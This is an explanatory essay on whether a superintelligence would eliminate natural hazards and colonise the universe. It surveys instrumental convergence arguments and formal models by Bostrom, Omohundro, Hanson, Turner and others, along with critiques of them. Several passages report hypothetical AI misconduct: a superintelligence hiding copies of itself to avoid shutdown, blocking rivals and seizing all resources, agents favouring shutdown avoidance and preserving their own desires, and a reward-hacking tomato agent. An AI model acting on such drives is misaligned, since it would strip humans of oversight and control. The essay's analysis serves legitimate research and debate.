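# Would a superintelligence remove natural threats and spread through the universe?

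## The claim and the terms it uses

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. It remains hypothetical, but philosophers and AI researchers often make two predictions about how one would behave. The first is that it would remove natural threats such as asteroids and pandemics, to protect itself or humanity. The second is that it would spread through the universe and use the matter and energy it found there. Writers often argue for both predictions on the grounds that safety and resources help with nearly any goal, so nearly any sufficiently capable agent would seek them.

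Either prediction could come true without the other. A superintelligence could protect the Earth for a billion years without ever leaving the Solar System, or spread through the galaxy and do nothing to stop the next pandemic among the people it left behind.

### The terms

A superintelligence is a system that would outdo the best people at almost everything people do with their minds, including physics and negotiation. A chess engine can beat every living player, but it isn't a superintelligence because it can do nothing else. Writers on the subject treat a superintelligence as an agent, meaning something that chooses actions to bring about certain results. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve a final goal. If a woman buys a train ticket to visit her sister, the visit is her final goal and getting the ticket is an instrumental one.

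Most of the debate depends on two theses about goals, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom put in their usual form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Bostrom's examples include an AI that wants only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, a Philippine island, or to calculate the decimals of pi. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so an agent can be intelligent and still have a silly or wicked goal. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but such a man could still plan very well. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, not how likely anyone is to build an AI that wants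 only to calculate pi. Bostrom adds that the thesis doesn't imply it would be easy to give a superintelligence a particular goal.

The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same instrumental goals, such as survival and resources. For example, an agent that wants to calculate decimals of pi and an agent that wants to cure malaria could both use more computers, and both would fail if someone switched them off halfway.

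A singleton is an agent that has no serious rival and can decide global policy alone. Examples would be a world government that no army, state or company could resist, or a superintelligence that had surpassed every competitor.

A von Neumann probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material it finds and sends them on. It is named after the mathematician John von Neumann, who studied self-reproducing machines. Suppose a probe reaches another star, mines an asteroid there and launches two copies, each of which does the same at its next stop. After 37 rounds, the newest generation would number more than 130 billion, roughly the number of stars in the Milky Way on the lower estimates, although the builder built only the first probe. The probes could spread only within the reachable universe, which is the region that a craft leaving now could ever reach, given the speed of light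 and cosmic expansion. Because that expansion is accelerating, astronomers can see galaxies that no probe launched today will ever reach.

Natural existential risk is the chance that a non-human cause, such as an asteroid, supervolcano or natural pandemic, ends humanity or its prospects. Most natural disasters fall far short of that. Even an earthquake that kills a hundred thousand people does not threaten the survival of the species. In his earlier paper *Existential Risks*, Bostrom wrote that humanity faced no significant existential risk before the middle of the twentieth century, with one probable exception, a comet or asteroid large enough to destroy the species.

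### The two arguments

In steps, the argument for expansion goes like this:

1. Most final goals gain from more resources, meaning matter, energy, computing power and time.
2. Most resources are in space.
3. For an agent with mature technology, getting them is cheap.
4. The agent has no stronger reason against getting them.
5. So the agent expands, and it goes on until cosmic expansion has carried the remaining matter out of reach.

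In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro started from the premise that most resources are in space, and concluded that AI systems would want to explore it and to be first in each region. Bostrom supplied the premise that anyone able to build von Neumann probes would need to build only one that works to colonise a large part of the observable universe.

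The conclusion depends heavily on the premise that an agent has no stronger reason against expanding, and this premise usually gets the least attention. The usefulness of resources gives an agent a reason to collect them, but it may also have reasons not to, such as a final goal that forbids expansion or a fear of what its own distant copies might become. Bostrom is more careful here than many who repeat him. He draws the conclusion for a superintelligent singleton with mature technology, and he concedes that an agent unsure whether it has powerful rivals faces strategic questions that nobody yet fully understands. The phrase "most final goals" is also imprecise, because what is true of most goals an agent could have may be false of most goals that engineers are likely to produce.

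An argument of the same build leads to the removal of natural hazards:

1. An agent whose final goal reaches into the future does better if it, or a successor with the same goal, survives to pursue it.
2. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural events could destroy the agent, its equipment or the things it values.
3. A superintelligence could prevent such events, limit the damage, or spread itself so widely that no single event would finish it.
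4. These precautions cost little next to what the agent stands to lose, and it has no stronger reason against them.
5. So the agent takes them, and the threats disappear or shrink to nuisances.

This argument is stronger for an agent that plans further ahead. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) classes natural hazards as "state risks", which add up the longer someone is exposed to them. A government that plans four years ahead can ignore an event that happens once in ten million years, but an agent that plans a billion years ahead cannot. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to "virtually" eliminate the natural risks to humanity, or at least make them survivable, for instance by colonising space, though he considers those risks comparatively small to begin with.

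But the numbered steps imply only that the agent would protect what it needs or values, which may not include people. An indifferent AI is a superintelligence whose final goals give no weight to human welfare. It would have good reason to deflect an asteroid headed for its power stations. But a virus that infects human lungs doesn't harm a machine, so once the AI no longer depends on human workers, it has no reason to develop a vaccine. Concluding that the agent would remove threats to humanity requires the further premise that it cares about people or needs them.

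Spreading out appears in both arguments, as a way to gather resources and as a way to survive disasters, which is probably why the two predictions are so often made together. It protects against some disasters better than others. It helps more against an asteroid, which strikes one planet, than against disease, which can follow settlers. *Space settlement and the time of perils* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who lists disease, war and tyranny among the dangers that are correlated across planets. Most protective measures don't require expansion. A fleet of asteroid deflectors, for example, can stay within the Solar System.

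### Possible, useful, likely, unlimited

Discussions of expansion conflate four claims: that expansion is possible, that it would be useful to the agent, that the agent would pursue it, and that the agent would pursue it without limit. Each claim is stronger than the one before it, so support for one does not establish the later ones.

Whether expansion is possible depends on physics and engineering, not on the agent's motives. A probe has to survive high-speed collisions with dust, brake at its destination, and build a working copy of itself from raw rock.

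Whether spreading through the universe is useful to a superintelligence depends on its goal. Every additional star helps if the goal is to calculate as many decimals of pi as possible, but a probe that arrives in a century is no help in winning a chess match this afternoon.

An agent can also see that something would be useful and still not pursue it. Many people would earn more in another city but stay where they are because other things matter more to them. In stating the instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom infers what agents are likely to do from what would be useful to them. He writes that certain instrumental values would raise the chances of success for a wide range of goals, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". This inference holds only if the agents notice that they have a reason to pursue these values, act consistently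 on their reasons, and have no better use for the effort. Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to be better at noticing such reasons, but he mostly assumes the other two conditions.

"Without limit" is the strongest of the four. An agent might take over the Solar System, or settle a few hundred stars as insurance, and stop there. Stopping would make particular sense for an agent with a bounded goal, meaning one whose value to the agent has an upper limit however many resources it spends. Expansion would continue to the edge of the reachable universe only if another probe were always worth sending, even after the agent owned a billion galaxies. Bostrom defends the claim at this strength, describing "unlimited resource acquisition" as a goal that an extremely wide range of final goals would generate.

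### Where the idea comes from

Much of this was already in dispute in the summer of 1996 on the extropian mailing list, an email forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change. The economist Robin Hanson had circulated an essay, *The Great Filter*, about why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations. The Great Filter was his name for whatever makes it rare for dead matter to give rise to a civilisation that expands visibly through space. Michael Wiik (1996), in a thread named after the essay, objected that a good future need not involve space travel, because people might satisfy the urge to expand in virtual worlds. Hanson (1996) replied that even the inhabitants of virtual worlds would want more hardware to run on. He saw no reason why every member of every advanced society should be uninterested in more matter and energy, and he thought a single exception would probably be enough.

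Dan Clemmensen (1996), in the thread *Darwinian Extropy*, dropped the exception. He imagined one superintelligence in control of an entire star system (a singleton, in the later vocabulary) that wants to maximise its computing speed and capacity. Sending mass to another star would leave it less to use at home, and any benefit would seem extremely distant to a mind that thinks so fast. It therefore uses up its own system and stays there. If every civilisation ends in a superintelligence that reaches this conclusion, that would explain why we see no signs of them.

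Hanson replied that whether star travel is "economical" depends on the preferences of whoever decides. He also did not see why computer hardware should fix a discount rate, the rate at which an agent values a result less the later it comes. Bostrom joined the discussion in late September. In a post to *Darwinian Extropy* (1996), he observed that a space mission would take a very small share of a superintelligence's capital and might bring returns for billions of years. Clemmensen's conclusion would then require a peculiar situation in which losing a little capital cripples the agent's computing but gaining more adds almost nothing to it.

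Clemmensen accepted that expansion was possible but denied that it was useful. His critics replied that its usefulness depends on what the agent wants. This matters more for the astronomical puzzle than for a forecast about AI. In *Dark matter and ET*, a 2005 list post, Hanson advised anyone predicting the behaviour of aliens to assume that their goals vary widely. If many civilisations have widely varying goals, some will probably expand, and even a few would be enough to make the empty sky puzzling. But if one superintelligence is built on Earth, knowing that goals vary widely isn't enough to predict whether it would expand.

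Later writers closed the gap by arguing that the goals hardly matter. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives*, written in 2007 and published in 2008, dealt with machines that people might build rather than aliens. It described "drives" to protect oneself and acquire resources, meaning tendencies that will be present in sufficiently advanced systems unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom kept the idea in 2012 but disliked the word "drive", because people have no drive to fill out a tax return even though filing one is useful. He combined the idea with the orthogonality thesis and extended the argument to the probes. His 2014 book brought it to far more readers.

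The prediction that a superintelligence would remove hazards has a separate history, in which writers usually assume that the superintelligence is benevolent. *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks* credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with suggesting that a "Friendly AI" could stop any other existential risk. The hope in *Top Three Strategies for Avoiding an Existential Risk*, an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, likewise rests on a superintelligence that "genuinely cares about our well-being".

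Yudkowsky himself came to expect something much worse. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with present methods would have goals nobody chose, would seek resources to pursue them, and would kill everyone in the process. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which says its research scientists believe that smarter-than-human AI will bring an unprecedented catastrophe if it arrives this decade. Others make a more hopeful prediction about space. In *The elephant in the space mission control room*, Giulio Prisco (2025) told successors to the old extropian list that artificial superintelligence "will fill the galaxy and the universe" with conscious minds, and that biological humans will not.

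Bostrom and Omohundro hold that a superintelligence would expand by default, because more resources would help it achieve almost any goal. Critics, including the philosopher David Thorstad, reply that great intelligence does not support this conclusion without further assumptions about what the agent wants and how it decides. Writers who follow Clemmensen hold that a superintelligence fully able to expand might have good reasons of its own to stay small.

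## The case that most goals favour expansion

Nobody knows what a superintelligence would want, but Bostrom suggests starting with its designers. If they manage to give it a particular goal, we can expect it to pursue that goal. A machine copied from a human brain might instead keep that person's motives. If we know neither the designers' goal nor the person's motives, we can still use the instrumental convergence thesis. People who predict expansion rely on this thesis because it requires so little knowledge of the agent.

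The article *Instrumental convergence* illustrates the idea with four goals: making paperclips, making diamonds, keeping a button pressed for as long as possible, and having sapient beings enjoy themselves. The best plan for making diamonds is a poor plan for making paperclips, but the best plans for all four goals probably transport matter and energy efficiently. Those who predict expansion think these plans would probably also collect resources from space.

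### The chess robot

Omohundro makes the argument using the example of a chess-playing robot. Its utility function, the numerical score it tries to maximize, rewards it for winning as many games as it can against good players. Computing power would help it win, and so would money for chess books and tutors. The robot has reason to acquire resources early, because it can then use them for longer and keep others from using them. So it looks for unclaimed resources, and nearly all of those are in space. The Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and the Sun is one of more than a hundred billion stars in the galaxy.

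Safety gives the robot another reason to spread. Damage usually happens in one place, so the robot would store its data in several places, and it might build copies of itself and scatter them so that losing one would matter less. Omohundro adds that each copy would still try to preserve itself, because it would be surer of its own commitment to chess than of anyone else's.

The example depends on the words "as many games as it can". A robot built to win a single tournament would have much less use for another star. Omohundro's own theory also limits expansion, through what he calls the resource balance principle. A rational system should divide its resources so that a little more used on any one part would add the same amount to its score. As long as another joule used on a better search algorithm wins more games than another joule used on rockets, the robot should stay at home and improve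 its chess. It would turn to expansion once the improvements that take fewer resources have run out, and how soon that happens depends on how many resources space travel comes to require.

### What mature technology changes

Bostrom calls it "entirely unwarranted" to suppose that a superintelligence with no society to impress might be content with enough computers to run its mind and a pleasant virtual world. The supposition is a natural one, because people collect far more than they need to stay alive, but often do it for status, friends or influence. Bostrom gives a series of reasons for rejecting it.

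The first concerns technology, by which he means ways of getting more of what the agent values from the same inputs. Whether a technology is an improvement depends on who is judging. Mechanised looms made textile production more efficient, but the handloom weavers who opposed them may have had good reasons. A singleton can judge by its own preferences alone. It would have reason to perfect any technology that helps it shape the world, probably including von Neumann probes and a very capable form of manufacturing, such as building things molecule by molecule.

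Better technology then changes what counts as a resource. Iron ore is worth little to someone without a furnace. An agent that could rearrange matter at will could turn almost any rock into something it wanted, including computers or living things. More computers would let it think faster and for longer, or run simulated civilisations. Spare matter could also become backup systems and perimeter defences. Computation, backups and defences are especially important to the argument because they help agents whose final goals don't mention them. A backup is as useful to an agent that wants to prove theorems as to one that wants to make paperclips. Bostrom thinks such projects could easily use far more than one planet.

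Expansion would take few of the agent's own resources. Von Neumann probes copy themselves, so the agent has to build only the first one that works. This also answers Clemmensen's worry about having less mass to use at home, because the agent gives up no more than the mass of a single probe.

Bostrom's argument applies to a wide range of goals because it doesn't require the agent to want another galaxy badly. If acquiring one takes almost no resources, the agent only has to value it slightly more than nothing. Bostrom applies this reasoning even to agents that care only about their home planet, want exactly 32 paperclips, or heavily discount the future.

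Bostrom expects a roughly spherical region of infrastructure, centred on the home planet and growing at some fraction of the speed of light. If its radius grows in proportion to the time *t* since the probes' launch, its volume grows as *t*³ and the volume added each year grows as *t*². The matter gained each year would grow less regularly because matter is clumped. Inside the Milky Way, which is roughly a disc, it would grow only as *t*. It would come in bursts as the probes reached nearby galaxies, then approach *t*² growth on scales where galaxies are spread fairly evenly, and finally fall to zero at the edge of the reachable universe. An agent that followed this plan would get most of its resources billions of years after the launch.

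Bostrom qualifies the argument in several ways. Investing in expansion may often not be worthwhile for an agent that can't easily acquire resources or convert raw matter into useful infrastructure. If other agents have already taken the accessible stars, a latecomer may have no room to expand. A superintelligence might also suspect that it lives in a simulation run by another superintelligence, and its best course would then depend on what kind of simulation it thought it was in. Bostrom also doesn't claim to know how a superintelligence would expand, since it might use physics that nobody has discovered yet.

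These limits exclude much of the period people worry about most, when a newly built superintelligence might have powerful competitors and no working probe. We can't infer from Bostrom's argument whether it would start preparing to leave the Solar System at that stage.

### A mathematical model

Omohundro and Bostrom argued for this claim in prose. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) builds a mathematical model and proves a version of the claim within it.

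Benson-Tilsen and Soares model a universe of *n* regions, each in some state. At every time step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each one. The resources assigned to a region determine which actions the agent can take there. The action and the region's current state then determine the region's next state and the resources the agent gets back. A resource is anything that makes more actions possible, so technology counts as well as energy and matter. To represent space travel, they make the agent's actions in a distant region have no effect until it has obtained and spent whatever the journey requires.

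The agent gives each region's state a score and adds the scores together:

*U*(*s*) = *U*₁(*s*₁) + *U*₂(*s*₂) + … + *U*ₙ(*s*ₙ)

Only the final state counts. From all the strategies that its resources allow, the agent picks one that leads to the highest total.

An agent is indifferent to a region if it gives every possible state of that region the same score. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that such an agent may still take resources from the region. They use the idea of a "cheap lunch", a course of action that yields new resources and eventually recovers any it uses. Their example is building solar panels, which takes energy at first but returns it later. If a cheap lunch is available in the region and needs only resources that the agent's best strategy leaves idle, then at least one of the agent's best strategies takes resources from that region. This shows only that the agent might take them,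 because a strategy that leaves the region alone could be equally good by the agent's own scoring.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares get a firmer conclusion by assuming that the extra resources are useful somewhere else. Suppose an agent cares only about decimals of pi, which it calculates in region A. It can score at most 100 using resources from outside region B, but could reach 120 by also taking energy from B. Every optimal strategy therefore takes something from B. This holds even if the agent cares slightly about B. If the best and worst states of B differ by only 5 points in its scoring, the 20 points it gains in A outweigh anything it could lose in B. The agent would leave B alone only if doing so mattered to it at least as much as using the resources elsewhere.

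"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" also includes a toy example called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of cells, and each cell contains a 0, a 1 or an X, which stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it a unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into an X. It can also spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or back. Its score is the number of 1s, with some regions counting for more than others. Suppose one region counts for nothing. As long as the other regions start with enough 0s to be worth changing, every optimal strategy burns all the cells in the worthless region except perhaps one. If two cells remained unburned there, the agent could burn one of them and use the energy to create a 1 somewhere that counts. If the region does count for something, the agent still changes it, turning its cells into 1s or burning them and leaving at most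 one 0.

In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent has reason to exploit any region that yields more useful resources than exploiting it consumes, even if other regions are richer. This counts against a hope they attribute to the physicist Frank Tipler, that resources in space are so abundant that powerful machines will simply leave humanity alone. They argue that the Earth would probably be worth exploiting, since a square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day and holds, on average, about a hundred million joules of chemical energy in living matter. The same reasoning supports expansion without limit, because an agent that owns a billion stars still gains from another if it yields more than it takes to exploit and the agent has a use for what it yields.

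The model assumes that reaching the next star yields at least as many resources as it uses. The formal definition of a cheap lunch is also stricter than the solar panel example suggests, because it requires every step to return at least the resources that went into it. A probe that burns fuel for a century before it mines anything doesn't meet that condition. Making each time step long enough to include both the fuel use and the mining would fix this, but for interstellar travel a step would have to last decades or centuries. In the model, this delay doesn't make the outcome worse for the agent, since only the final state matters.

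The model also scores each region separately and adds up the scores, so it can't represent an agent that wants to hold no more than ten star systems, whichever ten they are. That preference depends on the size of the whole territory, which no sum of separate scores can capture. The model therefore excludes one of the simplest reasons an agent could have to stop expanding.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge other simplifications: their agent always finds the best strategy, which would require it to be nearly omniscient, and it stands outside the universe it acts on. They argue that a powerful enough system that only approximates this behaviour would probably take the same resources if it could work out how. They also say their theorems will seem trivial to readers who already find Omohundro's argument obvious. The proofs are still useful because they identify the assumptions a critic could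 dispute: that the agent maximises a score of this kind, that it has a use for more resources, and that distant resources are worth travelling to reach.

### Expansion by selection

Hanson's *The Great Filter* reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that most agents want to expand. It notes that colonists who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to replicate would end up outnumbered. If a thousand civilisations stay at home and one sends out self-copying probes, that civilisation's descendants will eventually occupy most of the settled stars.

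*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) turned this remark into an economic model. Colonists send "seeds" to "oases" such as stars. A seed that lands safely grows into a colony, which later launches seeds of its own. Dust grains, cosmic rays or internal failures destroy many seeds on the way. If a colony launches *N* seeds and an average of one in *A* survives the trip, the colony founds *N*/*A* new colonies.

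Suppose the colonies at the leading edge each launch a thousand seeds, of which one in five hundred survives. Each colony then has two successors, one more than it needs to keep its line going. Some colonists could give up part of that surplus for speed, perhaps by launching earlier or flying faster at greater risk. Their descendants would become the new leading edge. This can continue until each colony at the front has only one successor on average, when none can go faster without its line dying out. By then the colonists at the front will behave as if only speed mattered, whatever the first colonists wanted.

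The pressure to keep moving also affects the design of the seeds. Hanson calculates that a trillion ordinary seeds would be worth no more than a million that could penetrate twice as far, or a thousand that could penetrate twice as far again. In two of the cases he analyses, however, colonists shouldn't launch until growth at home has slowed, so even those with the preferences that selection favours might stay in the Solar System while its economy was still speeding up.

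Unlike Bostrom's singleton, the agents that win this race use whatever supports fast growth and move on, without stopping to build vast defences or extract all the useful matter. Hanson compares them to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Selection therefore supports the prediction that expanders will spread furthest, but gives less support to the idea that they would use everything they reach.

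Hanson lists the argument's assumptions. Colonists' values must vary or be able to change, and colonies must be independent enough to act on their own values. Ownership of unsettled stars must be unenforceable. Colonization must also continue long enough, without running into another wave of colonists, for the fastest colonists to pull ahead.

A singleton could prevent all this. Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, imagines a strong central government that keeps every colonist's personality close to a single standard for a million years. If that standard personality preferred slow colonisation, colonisation would be slow. The government would have to take control early, while the home system was still growing or innovating quickly and could send richer, more advanced forces after anyone who broke away. Once growth at home slowed and a varied group of colonists had a long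 enough lead, the speed-of-light limit would stop the government from catching them. Hanson gave at least a 5 percent chance that his full set of assumptions would apply well to at least 5 percent of our descendants.

A single superintelligence that controls the Earth and prefers to stay there would face no selection pressure to expand, because there would be no competing colonists to outnumber it unless aliens arrived. We can use the selection argument to predict what kind of agent will end up with most of the stars, but that agent need not come from Earth.

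### An undivided universe

In *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that present methods would produce a superintelligence that cares about a hundred, ten thousand or even ten million strange things. Some of these preferences would be open-ended, meaning that no amount of resources could fully satisfy them. The superintelligence would therefore want to "claim all of the stars as resources" and to share them with as few other superintelligences as possible.

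The more preferences an agent has, the more likely it is that at least one favours expansion. If a single planet can satisfy 9,999 of an agent's ten thousand preferences, the remaining one could still give it a reason to acquire another galaxy. But with so many preferences, the agent might also have one that expansion would frustrate, such as a wish to leave distant stars as they are. The prediction that it will expand holds only if its insatiable preferences outweigh any that oppose expansion. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the leading defences of instrumental convergence fail to establish a version strong enough to show that AI systems would seek power and disempower humanity.

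Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that expands to the stars only late in its plan. It first makes sure that people can't shut it down, by hiding copies of itself and building factories and power supplies under its own control. It also stops anyone else from creating a competitor. This is urgent because a rival could destroy it or force it to divide the universe, and because people decide when that rival appears. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to prefer fast plans in general, since a plan that takes a week has fewer chances to go wrong than one that takes a century.

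The argument could also apply to groups. Suppose several superintelligences have agreed to divide the resources within reach. Each would lose part of its share if a newcomer joined, so they would have reason to keep newcomers out. This partly answers Bostrom's concern about rivals, because it suggests that a few powerful agents might behave towards everyone else much as a singleton would. But it assumes that they could agree on a division and trust one another to respect it across interstellar distances.

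### What would fill the space

Even an agent that wanted only paperclips would be making a mistake if it filled every star system with them as it expanded, because nothing would be there to defend them. It would know little about most of the universe when it set out, and a natural disaster or an unknown rival could threaten its work almost anywhere. It would need intelligence as well as stockpiles to respond to dangers it had not foreseen.

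The agent could not keep all of that intelligence in one place, because signals take too long to travel between stars. A message to the nearest star system and its reply take more than eight years, and a message across the Milky Way and back would take roughly two hundred thousand. By the time a central mind learned of an attack on a distant system, the system might have been lost for millennia. The agent would therefore do better to place capable minds throughout its territory and let them act on their own judgement. These minds would also have reason to specialise, since one near an unstable star would need different skills from one in a quiet region, and equipping every outpost for every possible danger would waste resources. Even an agent with a very dull final goal might therefore fill space with many different intelligences.

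This would be partly good news for people who hope to see lifeless matter turned into minds. How much of it was turned into minds would depend on how dangerous the universe is, and in a safe one the agent could still make mostly paperclips. The minds would also exist to help produce paperclips or protect them, and the argument gives no reason to expect that they would enjoy their lives. They might have no conscious experience, or they might live in constant anxiety because anxious guards made fewer mistakes.

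The founding agent would also find it hard to give the distant minds enough freedom to improvise while making sure that they still wanted paperclips after millions of years on their own. If its colonies came to want different things, the competition that Hanson describes could begin inside territory that a single agent had settled.

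## The case that expansion does not follow from intelligence

Sceptics, like Bostrom, can appeal to the orthogonality thesis. If a superintelligence could have almost any final goal, it could have one that expansion would frustrate. It might leave other planets alone because it values untouched nature. It might want to act only within the Solar System, or to use as few resources as it can. Developers might choose such a goal deliberately, since a company that wants a system to run a national power grid gains nothing if the system also has goals for other galaxies.

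These examples don't refute Bostrom, who claims only that most goals favour expansion. But his conclusion then depends on how common such exceptions are among the goals a real superintelligence might have, which nobody knows.

Sceptics also question whether a superintelligence would pursue one unchanging goal. People have several goals at once, and they can have a goal but do little about it, as when smokers want to quit but keep smoking. Their goals can also change, as when they convert to a new religion or abandon the politics of their youth. Bostrom concedes a separate point, that older civilisations might already have taken the accessible stars. That would limit what a newcomer could get, but the newcomer would still have reasons to try.

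The philosophers who have examined instrumental convergence most closely accept that resources are often useful, but they deny that we can infer from this what a superintelligence would do.

### From useful to pursued

Thorstad separates three claims that other writers tend to treat as one. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things, such as resources, would make agents with a wide range of goals more likely to succeed. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would try to get those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that they would try so hard that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

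Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Most people want a salary, but few would rob a bank to get more money, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world, partly because most people find the prospect unappealing.

Applied to space, the three claims are that expansion is useful, that a superintelligence would pursue it, and that it would do so without limit. But the comparison with bank robbery works less well for expansion than for a takeover of the Earth. A robbery has victims, while a probe that mines a lifeless asteroid near a distant star need not hurt anyone, so an agent with ordinary human scruples could launch one. Ordinary decency would be enough to stop an agent from disempowering humanity, which is the outcome Thorstad is writing about. To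 be deterred from expanding, it would need values that count against expansion itself, and fewer people hold those.

Writers who expect catastrophe often argue that engineers will build agents with the wrong goals. Thorstad answers that the goals would have to be very wrong. A system that valued green tea slightly too highly would have the wrong goal but would not be dangerous. To be dangerous, an agent would have to either hardly mind disempowering people or value something else so much that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the harm. An agent that cared only about decimals of pi would meet both conditions.

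Engineers have produced systems with odd goals. One team rewarded an agent for seeing fewer unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad thinks such failures come mainly from simple systems with crudely specified rewards, and that language models understand instructions much better. He asked GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence asked for decimals of pi would understand that nobody wanted it to dismantle a galaxy to find them.

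A model's answer to an imaginary case is weak evidence of what a system would do with real power. A system can also understand what people want without wanting it too.

### Counting reward functions

Informal arguments had left many sceptics unconvinced, so several researchers tried to prove that artificial agents would seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known theorem in 2021, and Thorstad explains it in detail before criticising it.

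The agent in their model moves among a finite number of states. A reward function gives each state a number, and the agent tries to get the highest total over time, with later rewards counting for less. A number γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much less. An agent with γ close to 1 is very patient.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as follows:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

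Here *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent could collect if it started in *s* and always chose well, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself. The average is over all the reward functions the agent might have, weighted by how likely we think each one is. Subtracting *R*(*s*) keeps a state from counting as powerful just because its own reward is high. The fraction at the front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. A state has a lot of power, in this sense, if an agent starting there could do well on average across the goals it might have.

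A small decision tree shows how the theorem works. The agent has two choices:

- **Shut down:** it stays in state X for good.
- **Carry on:** it chooses between states Y and Z, and stays in the one it chooses for good.

Suppose the three final states are worth 3, 2 and 1 in some order, and nothing else matters. We can assign these numbers in six ways. Shutting down leads to X, so it is best in the two cases where X is worth 3, and carrying on is best in the other four. If carrying on led to ten final states instead of two, it would be best in ten cases out of eleven.

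In the theorem, one option is better than another for "most" reward functions, roughly speaking, if at least as many rearrangements of the rewards among the states favour it as favour the other. This must be true whichever reward function, or probability distribution over reward functions, we start from. Turner and colleagues prove that, for most reward functions, a state has at least as much power as another if the futures available from it include a relabelled copy of all the futures available from the other. They also prove that moving towards the larger set of futures tends to be the best choice, as long as the agent has no other way to reach either set.

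Most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, because an agent that has shut down can only stay shut down. Turner and colleagues go on to conjecture that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

The theorem gives less support to expansion. An agent that stays in the Solar System can still do an enormous number of things there, and it can launch a probe next year. Staying therefore keeps most of the options that leaving would give it, though cosmic expansion carries some galaxies out of reach while it waits. An agent that cared only about keeping its options open might build a probe without launching it.

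Thorstad uses a thought experiment to raise another problem. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states that the agent can wander for ever but never leave. If the network is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, which would give us an easy way to make AI safe. One could object that a clever agent would see Dreamland as little different from being switched off, but this concedes that the number of states is a poor guide to what agents want.

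Counting the options in space runs into the same difficulty. A virtual world on one planet could have more distinguishable states than a galaxy of bare rock. A galaxy of computers could hold an even larger virtual world, but the agent would have a reason to build those computers only if it cared about the extra states.

The rearrangements are also a poor guide to the values an agent is likely to have. Thorstad imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers would make robbery the better choice, but that doesn't mean he could easily have turned out to be a robber. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, most rearrangements make a crime the best choice, but he is no more likely to commit one. To predict an agent's behaviour, we need to know how it acquired its values, which the theorem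 leaves out.

### Desires drawn at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow works out what we could still predict about a superintelligence, which he calls Sia, if we knew nothing about its desires.

Gallow begins with a gap like the one between Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit. A billion dollars would help him get many things he wants, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because he values the time it would take more than the money. Some people reply that a superintelligence could acquire resources at much lower cost. Gallow points out that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so calling the cost low assumes something about the agent's desires. This challenges Bostrom's point that an agent has to build only one probe. That probe would use a tiny part of the Solar System whatever the agent wanted, but an agent that hated to disturb other stars would strongly object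 to sending even one.

To represent complete ignorance, Gallow gives every possible course of history a random score for how well it satisfies Sia. Every history has the same expected score, each score is as likely to be a given distance above that average as below it, and knowing one history's score doesn't help predict any other's. Histories can differ in what Sia does as well as in the final result. Sia might want decimals of pi, for example, but prefer not to interrupt its calculations to build a spacecraft. According to Gallow, many formal studies of convergence, including those by Turner's group and by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, exclude preferences about how a goal is reached.

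If Sia has only two options, such as staying at home or launching probes, the random draw makes Sia equally likely to prefer either, however complicated the situation. With more options or a series of choices, Gallow finds three biases.

The first is towards options that leave less to chance. Sia rates an option by averaging the scores of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and averages vary less than single scores. Suppose the scores come from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and an option's outcomes have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on. The standard deviation of the option's rating is then

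σ√(*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …)

This is σ for an option with one certain outcome and σ/2 for an option with four equally likely outcomes. The certain option is therefore more likely to be the best on the list, and also the worst. Sending self-copying machines to unexplored stars seems to leave much to chance, so this bias may count against expansion.

Sia is also biased towards keeping its present desires. Suppose it can either keep them and then choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make it choose *a*. Keeping them lets it get whichever of two outcomes it likes better, while changing them leads to a single third outcome. If Sia's scores for all three outcomes are drawn from the same bell curve, the better of the first two beats the third two times in three.

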